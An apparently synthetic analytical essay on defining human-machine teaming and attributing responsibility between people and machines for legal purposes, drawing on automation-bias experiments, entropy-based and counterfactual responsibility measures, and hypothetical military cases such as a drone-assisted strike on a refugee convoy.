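# The definition of human-machine teaming and its consequences for law and regulation

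## What human-machine teaming is and what a legal definition must do

Human-machine teaming means at least one person and one machine working on a task together, with the people treating the machine as more than a tool. The phrase comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, and has spread into military, medical and automotive research. Researchers disagree about what makes the machine a member of the team. Some look at what the team achieves, others at how its members work together, for instance whether they share authority or goals. Lawmakers face a similar question whenever a rule depends on whether a person or a machine made a decision, or on who had control when something went wrong.

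Three examples show the range of human-machine teaming. A military pilot flies with several uncrewed aircraft that carry sensors. The pilot gives them an area to search. The aircraft pick their own routes, classify what they detect and send the results to the cockpit. The pilot can redirect them but has no time to check every classification. In a hospital, a doctor reads a scan on which software has outlined areas that may be diseased. The doctor can accept or dismiss each outline, and signs the report. On a motorway, a car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over if the system fails.

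Most people would probably call the drones teammates more readily than the driving assistance. Specialists disagree about autopilots. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) treat an autopilot as a tool and an autonomous drone as a potential teammate. They write that a pilot sets an autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, but would recoil from a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. Julie Obenauer Motley, in Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, lists airline autopilots among the early human-machine teaming systems already in wide use.

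### The basic vocabulary

A tool carries out assigned functions on instruction. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on AI for military use, gives the example of an infantry soldier's gun, helmet and map. The soldier relies on them heavily, but they are not team members because the reliance is one-way. Drawing on research on all-human groups, the committee defines a team as two or more members who have common goals and assigned roles and are interdependent, meaning that each member's work depends on what the others do. The committee therefore excludes subordinates who each report to an officer and receive separate orders. By that reasoning, the pilot's drones are not team members either if each one merely reports to the cockpit and waits for its next order.

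Automation does a narrow, predefined task in place of a person. Autonomy usually means a capacity to choose actions without human control, including in situations that the designers did not foresee. Lyons and colleagues use roughly these meanings, and tie automation to tools and autonomy to potential teammates. They also concede that the distinction depends on the observer, since machines follow algorithms either way. The National Academies committee assesses autonomy one function at a time, by asking whom the machine is independent from and what it is independent to do. On its account, space hardware that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions shows high autonomy for that function. Lyons and colleagues would presumably call the same response automation, because engineers fixed it in advance. Drafters who borrowed the word "autonomous" from this literature would have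 to choose between the two senses.

Neither property is enough to make a team. As Motley points out in the Brookings commentary, a system can act without human input and still not work side by side with anyone.

Under supervision, a person monitors a machine and may stop or correct it, but does not share the task with it. The driver's case fits this best. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment that illustrates different degrees of supervision. Participants monitored four software agents that searched for targets. At the "manual" setting, the agents detected objects and the participant identified them. At "advice", the agents suggested an identification, and at "consent", they marked one for the participant to confirm or change. At "veto", the agents' decision stood unless the participant stepped in. Consent and veto differ only in the default, which determines what happens when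 the participant is busy. The study's title uses the word "teammates", though the veto setting looks much like supervision.

### Where the idea came from

Human-machine teaming began as a question about how to divide work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that set out, in eleven statements, what people and machines each do better. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Critics objected that an item-by-item comparison misses how people and machines complement each other. Others call the list outdated. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* addresses that complaint by reporting a vote in which 249 engineering students judged, for each statement, whether people or machines now perform better.

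*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership between people and computers that was closer than a division of labour. Licklider had tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over that work and help people formulate problems, fast enough to keep up with events. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. He distinguished this partnership from machines that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and from "semi-automatic" systems, in which people mainly do what engineers failed to automate. A driver who watches a car steer itself is arguably part of a semi-automatic system in this sense. Licklider wrote that no true symbiosis existed yet, and he expected human and computer contributions to blend in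 many operations until analysts could hardly separate them.

By the early 2000s, human-factors researchers were asking how to make automation a "team player". Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers must build in observability and directability from the start. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability means that they can redirect it when they see a need. Two years later, Klein, Woods and colleagues noted in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that partners in a joint activity rarely announce that they are still taking part, and depend on subtle signals to show it.

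Armed forces took up the term in earnest from about 2018, when the British Ministry of Defence published a concept note titled *Human-Machine Teaming*. Lyons and colleagues write that one attraction is that, in theory, fewer soldiers can carry out the same mission. Motley describes a more modest system already in use, MAGIC CARPET, which helps US Navy pilots land on aircraft carriers. The pilot maintains the flight path while the computer makes most of the hundreds of small corrections that a landing normally requires, leaving fewer than ten to the pilot.

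The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that calling a machine a "teammate" overstates what designers can deliver. He preferred names such as "supertools", which make clear that the human stays in control. The National Academies committee answered that militaries have long worked with birds and other animals, and that calling a machine a teammate does not imply that it equals a person in authority or responsibility. It conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates, but valued the term as a goal for developers. That is a good reason for engineers to use it, but legislators need a term that classifies the systems people already use.

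### Rival names

The most common alternative terms are human-autonomy teaming, human-AI teaming and crewed-uncrewed teaming (formerly "manned-unmanned"). Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues observe in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that the parallel labels for human-machine interaction merely specify the type of machine. The same seems true of most teaming labels. "Crewed-uncrewed", for example, distinguishes vehicles with people on board from those without, but doesn't specify who makes which decisions.

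In their survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) assign low to medium autonomy to human-machine teaming and high autonomy to human-autonomy and human-AI teaming. Actual usage gives this distinction little support. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, mapped 299 connected papers, reviewed the 45 most central and found no consistent definition or terminology. They warn of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two names must refer to two different things. For legal purposes, the three names are best treated as one term applied to different machines.

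### What a definition does in law

A loose definition makes research somewhat less clear, but in law it has consequences for particular people. Legislators define the class of things a rule applies to, and companies, officials and courts use that wording to decide which cases the rule covers. The wording may also determine who has a duty, such as whoever "operates" or "supervises" a system, and what a party has to prove. If a statute required hospitals to register every human-machine team, a hospital's lawyer would first ask whether a doctor using image-reading software counts as one, and then what record of the doctor's work could show it.

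Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived requirements for legal definitions from EU and US legal principles. A definition should exclude cases that need no regulation, include cases that do, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Schuett was concerned with the term "artificial intelligence", but the same requirements apply to human-machine teaming. For human-machine teams, they can be reduced to three, and a fourth needs to be added.

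**It covers the right cases.** The easier mistake is to cover too much. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) holds that virtually no advanced system is usable without some training, familiarity or grasp of its limits, so nearly all call for some degree of human-machine teaming. A statute with that scope would cover the drones, the scan software, the driving assistance and most of the other equipment in the hospital, though the view may be sound advice for people who train operators. The less obvious mistake is to cover too little. Schuett notes that if AI means systems that achieve their goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians falls outside the definition. A definition of teams that requires good teamwork would likewise exclude the worst-designed pairings.

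**Officials can apply it with the evidence they have.** Schuett gives the Turing test as an example of an unworkable criterion, because courts could not run it every time they had to classify a system. For teams, the relevant facts include who saw the machine's output and who could change it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related collaboration in full and found that, even in this specialist literature, only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. A car's data log may record some facts better, such as when the driver touched the wheel, but it is unlikely to show whether driver and car shared a goal.

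**It stays stable as technology changes.** A legal definition written in 1951 and based on what machines could not do then would have needed constant revision. Broad wording lasts longer, but Schuett acknowledges that the more broadly drafters define a technique, the less precise the definition becomes. Motley warns that machines that learn in use may change so much that earlier testing no longer applies. A classification based on the machine's behaviour could stop applying for the same reason.

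**It is hard to evade by relabelling.** Schuett does not list this demand, but it follows from the requirement that a rule be effective. A company could try to avoid duties on automated decisions by describing its software as half of a human-machine team and appointing someone to approve the output, or avoid duties on teams by calling the same software a tool. The audit by Shi and colleagues shows that the word "team" is a poor guide to how people and AI work together, even where nobody has a legal motive to choose it. Team or collaboration terms appeared in 14 of 27 papers on one person with one AI system, and in 20 of 23 on groups of several people. (They chose the papers to bring out contrasts, so these shares are not estimates for the whole field.) An endoscopist who reviews videos of lesions with AI support can be given the same label as a simulated intensive-care team that coordinates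 with an AI agent, although only the intensive-care study gives direct evidence about how clinicians work together.

### Whether the confusion reaches the law

Researchers lack a shared definition. For *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) collected papers that use the phrase "human-AI team". At one step they discarded 111 of 252 because these used the phrase only for the performance of a system with people and AI in it, without further describing the arrangement. They then sorted 54 experiments by how the members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated. They found five main types, plus eight experiments that matched no other. In one paper, a person and facial-recognition software controlled entry to a building; in another, two people and an AI carried out a simulated aerial photography mission. In 18 of the experiments, the human accepted or rejected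 a recommendation and made the final decision, as the doctor does with the scan. Many would call that using a tool.

It is harder to show that this ambiguity also causes problems in law. Motley writes that the range of technologies the term covers poses a challenge for policymakers, and the political scientist Heather Roff, in a talk for the Australian air force, called for clear definitions and boundaries to guide policy. These worries are reasonable, but Motley names no rule that has failed because of the ambiguity.

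The law may not always need a precise definition. Courts routinely deal with imprecise words, though Schuett replies that vagueness comes in degrees and that leaving a very vague term to judges only moves the problem to them. A legislature can also keep a vague word and put the substance elsewhere. Schuett called the definition of AI in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act an "empty shell" because annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses supplied the substance. Some rules may not need the category at all. The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, whom Schuett quotes, would regulate unsafe driving without deciding whether a car with autonomous features is a robot.

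The ambiguity therefore causes legal problems only where a rule depends on team status, or on a related concept such as human involvement or control, and competing definitions give different answers on the same facts. If traffic law makes the driver responsible for watching the road regardless of what the car is called, a dispute over whether the car is a teammate does not affect that duty. But suppose a patient's right to contest a diagnosis depended on whether software alone had made it. The outcome could then depend on whether the doctor and the software counted as a team.

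## Why human and machine contributions are hard to separate

A rule that depends on who made a decision can be applied only if someone can tell the human's contribution from the machine's. This is often difficult in a human-machine team, because the human's actions shape the machine's output, which in turn shapes what the human does next. Some writers include this two-way influence in their definition of teaming. It also creates a practical problem for investigators, because by the time a decision is final, the human and the machine have each shaped the other's contribution to it.

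Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, argue that two-way communication makes it hard to assign responsibility within military teams. They illustrate this with hypothetical cases of an air attack, a naval engagement and a foot patrol.

### One attack, step by step

In the air attack, a pilot destroys a convoy that sensor drones have assessed as a legitimate military target. Investigators later find that the convoy contained fleeing refugees and that the drones had misinterpreted the sensor data. Walker-Munro and Assaad modelled the drones on the Royal Australian Air Force's Loyal Wingman project. Christian Enemark, who writes on the ethics of drone warfare, notes that some states plan to acquire armed drones of this kind to fly alongside crewed aircraft.

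Walker-Munro and Assaad take only a few sentences to describe the case, in which the drones made a mistake and the pilot acted on it. Most of the two-way influence between pilot and drones lies in details that a real mission would add. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) divides any shared decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. These stages are a convenient way to add the missing details.

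**Acquiring information.** The pilot chooses the area the drones search, and therefore which roads they watch. The drones then choose which vehicles to follow and which images to send. If they send a picture of a covered lorry but not an earlier one of children climbing into it, the pilot cannot know that anything is missing.

The drones' software analyses the convoy by estimating how likely it is to be military, and labels it a target if the estimate passes a threshold. As Douer and Meyer point out, the threshold reflects how serious the designers consider each kind of error, such as hitting civilians or letting an enemy escape, and the operator may weigh those errors differently. If the pilot's squadron had lowered the threshold a week earlier, after the drones missed two supply columns, the label on the pilot's screen would be partly the squadron's work.

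When the pilot selects an action, the display offers two buttons, "engage" and "keep tracking". The pilot chooses freely between them, but might have chosen differently if there had been a third button marked "request a closer look". The pilot may also have influenced how the software labels targets. If the pilot changed a "civilian" label to "military" that morning, and the software adjusts to corrections, that change may have caused the afternoon's mistake.

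Tasks can move between a pilot and drones during a mission. The pilot might hand over tracking during the approach and take it back before firing. Douer and Meyer mention systems that take control by themselves when an emergency develops too fast for a person to react, as automatic braking does in cars. Who was in control may therefore depend on the exact second being examined.

Over time, the human and the machine also adapt to each other. The pilot learns that the labels are usually right and opens fewer of the images. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes software that continuously learns about its user. The human's adaptation can persist after the partnership ends. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the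 researchers took it away. The drones may therefore influence even the judgements that the pilot makes alone.

The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* concludes that agency in human-machine teams is "distributed" and cannot be understood by considering the human and the machine in isolation. That is right about the decision as a whole, but investigators may well be able to show that the software mislabelled a clear image, or that the pilot never opened it. If they find both faults, it is hard to decide how much of the attack to attribute to each.

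Walker-Munro and Assaad suggest that the pilot might have averted the disaster by seeing the convoy directly. They recall that in the Second World War the RAF did not let the "Dambusters" crews drop their bombs until they could see the dams. A direct view would have given the pilot a source of information independent of the drones.

### Overruled and corrupted machines

In the naval case, a destroyer's automated defences assess an approaching aircraft as benign. The captain believes it is preparing to attack and opens fire, but the aircraft turns out to be an allied fighter. In a similar real incident in 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

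Walker-Munro and Assaad present the naval case as another example of two-way influence that obscures responsibility. Of the three cases, it is arguably the one in which the human and machine contributions are easiest to separate. The captain and the machine disagreed, the ship's log would presumably show both assessments, and the captain's prevailed. When human and machine agree, as they did over the convoy, the log contains only one conclusion and doesn't show who contributed what.

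An enemy has hacked an armed robot teamed with one of the soldiers on the foot patrol. The robot gives false threat warnings, which look the same to the soldier as real ones, and the soldier opens fire and kills a member of the platoon. A third party has contributed to the soldier's decision through the machine.

### How advice changes human judgement

The three cases are hypothetical, but experimenters can measure how much a machine's advice influences people. Most of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

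Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

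In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the system's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Only about half of these trials contained wrong advice. In that half, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets' training may explain the difference, though Kahn and colleagues concede they cannot prove it.

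Even the higher figures probably understate the effect. Judging by the number of trials, they include trials where the participant's first answer was already wrong, so the advice had no correct answer to overturn. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, uses a stricter measure, which is how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. The same problem affects a second finding by Kahn and colleagues, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. They coded every unchanged answer as a rejection, apparently including answers that already matched the advice.

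The adviser's supposed record influenced the cadets more than whether it was a machine. The switching rate was 8.5 per cent when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. By comparison, the cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of trials with an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent with a human one. So the way a manufacturer describes its system can affect what the user decides.

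Participants in a simulated drone war followed advice much more readily. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of aerial images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall what it had contained. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. It told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, little better than chance.

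Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task ambiguous and never told participants whether they had been right, so the result does not apply to every use of advice. The convoy pilot's position is similar, though, in that the pilot may get no confirmation during a mission that the earlier labels were correct.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed annotations that carried an AI label. Participants were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

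Professionals such as pilots and radiologists may be less susceptible to automation bias than paid volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies of such experts found only weak evidence of it.

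All these experiments can isolate the effect of advice because the researchers know what people decide without it. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to identify a terrorist among several suspects. Nobody in the unaided group chose suspect C, but 35 per cent did in the group told that an AI system had chosen C. The advice almost certainly accounts for all those choices. The convoy pilot saw the drones' label before forming any opinion, so no comparable baseline exists.

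### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (in the 2018 article) avoid the need for an unaided baseline. They ask how much of the outcome remains open once the machine's output is known. Their measure uses entropy, written H, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of zero. For a machine that classifies objects and a person who has the final word, Douer and Meyer define the human share as

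H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the team takes and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that is left for someone who knows the classification. In their model only the person can be the source of what is left. The ratio is 1 if the classification is no help in predicting the action, and 0 if it settles the action completely. (For more complex systems, everything that the machine sensed, calculated and selected takes the place of Y.)

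Suppose the drones label half of all vehicles as targets. The pilot follows the label 90 per cent of the time and departs from it equally often in each direction. Attacking and holding fire are then equally likely, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the label is known, the action has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

H(Z|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

The pilot's share is about 0.47. If the pilot follows the label 99 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.08.

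Someone who overrides only one label in ten can still have a share of 0.47, because the measure reflects how unpredictable the overrides make the outcome, not how many there are. A few overrides that nobody can foresee add a good deal of uncertainty.

For the same reason, the measure does not depend on whether the overrides are good. A pilot who overrides one label in ten after careful study and a pilot who overrides one in ten at random both get 0.47. If the second pilot overrides one in four instead, the share rises to 0.81. A pilot who always does the opposite of what the label indicates gets zero, because the label still predicts the action perfectly.

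Douer and Meyer's measure also gives no credit for careful agreement. If a pilot examines every vehicle through binoculars, ignores the drones, and reaches the same conclusion as they do 99 times in 100, that pilot's share is 0.08, the same as for a pilot who presses "engage" without looking. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this by describing the quantity as the human's *unique* contribution, but a court would surely want to distinguish the two pilots.

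Two-way influence causes a deeper problem, because the formula treats Y as the machine's own work. If the squadron lowered the threshold, Y already reflects that decision, but the formula attributes it to the machine. If the software learns from the pilot's past choices until it can predict 99 per cent of them, the pilot's share drops from 0.47 to 0.08, although he or she decides exactly as before. The formula wrongly treats the drones' copying as their influence on the pilot.

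Douer and Meyer restrict the method to systems whose probabilities stay stable. If a team is still learning, they suggest repeating the calculation until the results stop changing. This accounts for changes over time but doesn't address copying, because a machine that copies its user may be stable.

The measure is more convincing as a check on system designs. Douer and Meyer applied it to a model of a weapon that finds and classifies targets while an operator decides whether to engage. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent, even though the operator had the final word. When time pressure was ignored, it made no difference whether the weapon waited for the operator's approval or went ahead unless the operator stopped it. These results assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how accurate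 the machine is.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer tested their predictions in a laboratory experiment, reported in the 2019 paper. Sixty students played the part of a factory inspector, judging from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was intact or defective. Intact and defective items overlapped in length, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green square showed an automated system's classification of the item. The items were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the other half. Each student completed 100 trials with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one.

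The researchers calculated the share an ideally rational person would have, measured the actual share from the students' choices, and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student's own ability | System's ability | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
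| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction failed badly in one condition, where students were poor at the task and had a good system. They should have left nearly everything to the system, but their measured share was almost four times the calculated share. They overestimated their own ability and did worse than the system would have done alone. A large human share therefore does not show that the human's involvement was useful.

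In a second experiment, with 30 students who were all poor at the task, the researchers changed only the system's threshold. One version weighted errors as the students did, and the other flagged far more items as defective. The students' measured share was 43 per cent with the first version and 85 per cent with the second. The designer's choice of threshold nearly doubled the human share, although neither the students nor the system had become better at telling the items apart. This suggests that the share does not belong to the human alone.

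Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the group averages for how much students felt they had contributed and for their measured share had a correlation of 0.94. Further analysis suggested that students judged their contribution mainly by how good they thought the system was, and less by what they had done. That rule of thumb worked well in a simple task with immediate feedback, which the convoy pilot does not have.

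*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants read about mistakes with moral consequences, where it was unclear how two partners shared responsibility. Participants assigned more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI system than to one whose partner was another human, apparently because they considered the AI less autonomous. They did so even when they imagined themselves in the human's role. The studies did not compare these judgements with a calculated share of responsibility, so they cannot show that people blame the human too much, but they suggest that people shift blame towards the human when the partner is a machine, whatever the human contributed.

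### From averages to a single event

The data for the entropy measure are not always easy to get. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), the first applied demonstration, covered a simple automated system and one type of failure, and noted that some roles in an organisation have too few people to survey. The measure also describes an average over many decisions, whereas an investigation into the convoy concerns one attack. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) acknowledges that nobody can compute the average measure from a single event, and proposes two other measures.

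One of them estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three sets of probabilities: those that a rational person would reach from the machine's information alone, from personal observation alone, and from both together. If D is the distance between two sets of probabilities (Douer and Meyer use the Jensen–Shannon distance), the human share is

D(both, machine) / [D(both, machine) + D(both, own)]

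The closer the combined estimate is to the machine's, the smaller the share.

The other measure rates how reasonable the person's action was, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action.

In a worked example, a system raises an alert about an object. One object in five is a true signal, and given the system's error rates, the alert alone implies a 72 per cent chance that this is one. The person's own observation alone implies a 1 per cent chance, and the two together imply 8 per cent. On the paper's distance measure, the combined estimate is 0.58 from the estimate based on the alert and 0.16 from the one based on the observation, so the person supplied about 79 per cent of the information. The person ignores the alert, which is the right choice on the evidence and gets the full score of 1 for reasonableness, even though the alert was correct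 in this instance.

The destroyer captain could use this argument. If the captain had strong independent evidence of an attack, overruling the machine might have been reasonable even though it ended in disaster. If the convoy pilot saw only what the drones transmitted, the pilot had no observations to add, so the combined estimate equals the machine's and the pilot's share is zero. It stays zero even if the pilot could easily have flown closer and looked. The measure is based on the information a person had, but an inquiry will often focus more on what they should have obtained.

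### Counterfactual methods

Another approach, used by both courts and engineers, is to ask whether the harm would have occurred if one member of the team had acted differently. In the convoy case, the pilot would presumably have held fire if the drones had labelled the vehicles correctly, and the wrong label would have hurt nobody if the pilot had held fire anyway. The test therefore identifies both as causes of the attack but doesn't show how much each contributed.

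The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern treat responsibility as a matter of degree. In the version that Douer and Meyer describe, a member's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make that member's action decisive. The pilot and the drones were each decisive already, so N is zero and both get the full score of 1. Now suppose two drones label the convoy separately, either label is enough to trigger an attack, and both labels are wrong. Neither drone is decisive, because the other would have triggered the attack anyway. Changing one drone's label would make the other drone decisive, so N is one and each drone gets 1/2.

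*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that this model was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people assign responsibility in a group game. Douer and Meyer object that the model treats actions and outcomes as certain, and that people and machines are rarely simple substitutes for each other.

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) extends the method to teams that follow a plan. It represents the plan as a set of equations and shows that, for many plans of interest, a computer can work out each member's responsibility efficiently. But the equations for a human-machine team are hard to write, because they would have to specify how the pilot would have reacted to a different label, and how the drones would have labelled the convoy if the pilot had not corrected them that morning.

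In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) compare the team with a human-only process. They consider systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. If using the AI raises the probability of a wrong decision from, say, 3 to 5 per cent, they measure the blame for choosing to use it as two percentage points. They reduce this figure if the AI makes decisions cheaper.

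To assign responsibility for a mistake, Qi and colleagues ask whether people working alone would also have made it. If not, the mistake was avoidable, and the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism are responsible. If people would have made the same mistake, responsibility depends on whether the AI flagged the case. If it did, the human who decided is responsible. If it did not, the AI and the designer are responsible, even though a flag would have changed nothing. They admit that this last result may seem counterintuitive, but justify it by a standard of how a responsible AI system ought to behave.

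At that point the method no longer traces causes. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causation, which concerns the chain of events, from attribution, which is a judgement about who ought to bear responsibility. Someone has to make that judgement before a formula can include it.

The convoy case also shows that the human-only comparison has no fixed baseline. Without the drones, the pilot might never have found the vehicles. An investigator could compare the attack with one by a pilot who had to see the target, one by a squadron that used a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, or no mission at all. These comparisons may give different answers, and the method does not determine which is right.

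### What the methods need

The methods also require different records, and for the convoy each would run into a gap.

| Method | Records needed | Likely gap in the convoy case |
|---|---|---|
| Average share (Douer and Meyer) | Many pairs of machine output and final action, from a period when neither side was changing | Software updates, new thresholds and the pilot's changing habits |
| Single-event measures (Douer and Meyer) | The machine's error rates, how common targets are, what the person observed, and the value placed on each outcome | What the pilot noticed and how much weight it carried |
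| Degree of responsibility, 1/(N+1) | Every member's action, and the rules by which those actions produced the outcome | How the pilot would have reacted to a different label |
| Human-only comparison (Qi and colleagues) | A causal model, whether the machine flagged the case, and how people decide the same cases unaided | A realistic version of the mission without drones |

Machine logs can fill some of these gaps if they include the software version, the threshold and who set it, and any corrections by the user. The person's own judgement is harder to record. Experimenters ask for it before they reveal the machine's advice. A hospital could likewise have the doctor record a first reading of the scan before the software's outlines appear. This method would not work for a pilot who must decide in seconds and sees the convoy only through the drones, because the pilot has no chance to form a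 judgement without the machine.

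## Definitions based on results neither could reach alone

Under a results-based definition of teaming, a person and a machine are a team if together they achieve something that neither could achieve alone. Whoever applies this definition does not have to divide the credit between them, but still has to find out what each could have done without the other. Measuring how much a person contributed to a decision raises a similar problem, because investigators usually need some idea of what that person would have decided unaided.

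### What Madni and Madni wanted the definition for

*Architectural Framework for Exploring Adaptive Human-Machine Teaming Options in Simulated Dynamic Environments* (Madni and Madni, 2018) defines a human-machine team as a combination of people and "cyber-physical elements" that work together toward goals "unachievable by either individually". Cyber-physical elements are machines, such as drones, in which software controls physical parts. The Australian Army defines teaming in similar words.

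Madni and Madni wanted to give engineers a framework for comparing, in simulation, different ways of sharing work between people and machines. In their example, a C-130 cargo aircraft is parked on a landing strip, and a few of the troops it carried stay to guard it while the rest leave on their mission. The guards' commander has a laptop connected to ground sensors, cameras, robot sentries and drones. If a drone meets a threat it cannot identify, its operator may have to stop giving it general commands and steer it by hand. Engineers can simulate that switch to see how it affects the operator's workload and the aircraft's security.

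For this purpose the definition works well enough. If the few soldiers could guard the aircraft equally well without the machines, there would be little reason to design a team. Madni and Madni also accept that the members' abilities overlap. They would assign tasks that people and machines both do well, such as choosing between options, to whichever has capacity to spare. This is compatible with the definition as long as the "goal" is the whole mission and not each task within it. But even here the word "unachievable" is ambiguous, because a hundred soldiers could presumably guard the aircraft without robots.

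### A strict and a weaker reading

On a strict reading, there is some required standard that the human alone and the machine alone both miss, and the pair meets it. On a weaker reading, the pair only has to do better than its better member. Researchers call this second result "synergy" or "complementarity", and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property of an interaction. (Taken literally, "pursue" would also cover pairs that try and fail, but then any pair with an impossible goal would be a team.)

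Suppose a hospital requires 95 per cent of scans to be read correctly. The doctor alone gets 88 per cent right, the software alone 92 per cent, and the two together 96 per cent, so they are a team under both the strict and the weaker test. An update then raises the software's own accuracy to 96 per cent, while the pair's stays at 96. They are no longer a team under the strict test, because the software now meets the hospital's standard alone, or under the weaker test, because the pair does no better than the software. If the pair had improved to 98 per cent, they would have remained a team under the weaker test only. In either case, the doctor does the same work and still signs the report.

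With h, m and p for the accuracy of the human, the machine and the pair, and s for the standard, the two tests are

strict: max(h, m) < s ≤ p

weaker: max(h, m) < p

Every pair that passes the strict test also passes the weaker one, but the reverse holds only for some standards. With the original figures, these are the standards above 92 and up to 96 per cent. The pair would therefore no longer count as a team under the strict test if the hospital lowered its requirement to 90 per cent or raised it to 97.

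Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* that the best practical example of human-machine teaming may be a 2005 chess competition in which two inexperienced players with three PCs beat grandmasters and supercomputers. A present-day chess program could win that competition by itself, so two amateurs using one would be pursuing a goal that the machine can reach alone.

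### The driving objection

Walker-Munro and Assaad object that the definition fails for driving. People can drive without a machine's help and machines can drive without a person's, so when a car and its owner share the driving, either could reach the goal alone. The objection holds even if only the person can drive alone. A licensed driver can get home without help, so a motorway driver whose car steers within its lane would not be part of a team under the definition, even if no machine had ever driven unaided.

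The shared car may still meet the definition if the goal is described more precisely than "getting home". Perhaps the driver and the car together crash less often than either would alone, and the goal is to get home at that lower risk. But a goal of driving "more safely than either" just restates the weaker reading, and someone would have to collect crash data to find out whether the pair achieves it.

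The reply also makes the answer depend on who describes the goal. The manufacturer might say the goal was to keep crashes below a rate that neither member reaches alone. A passenger injured on the way to the airport might say it was to get to the airport. A haulage firm with the same technology in its lorries might say it was to let one driver cover a longer route without exhaustion. All three descriptions could be accurate, and the definition gives a court no reason to prefer one of them.

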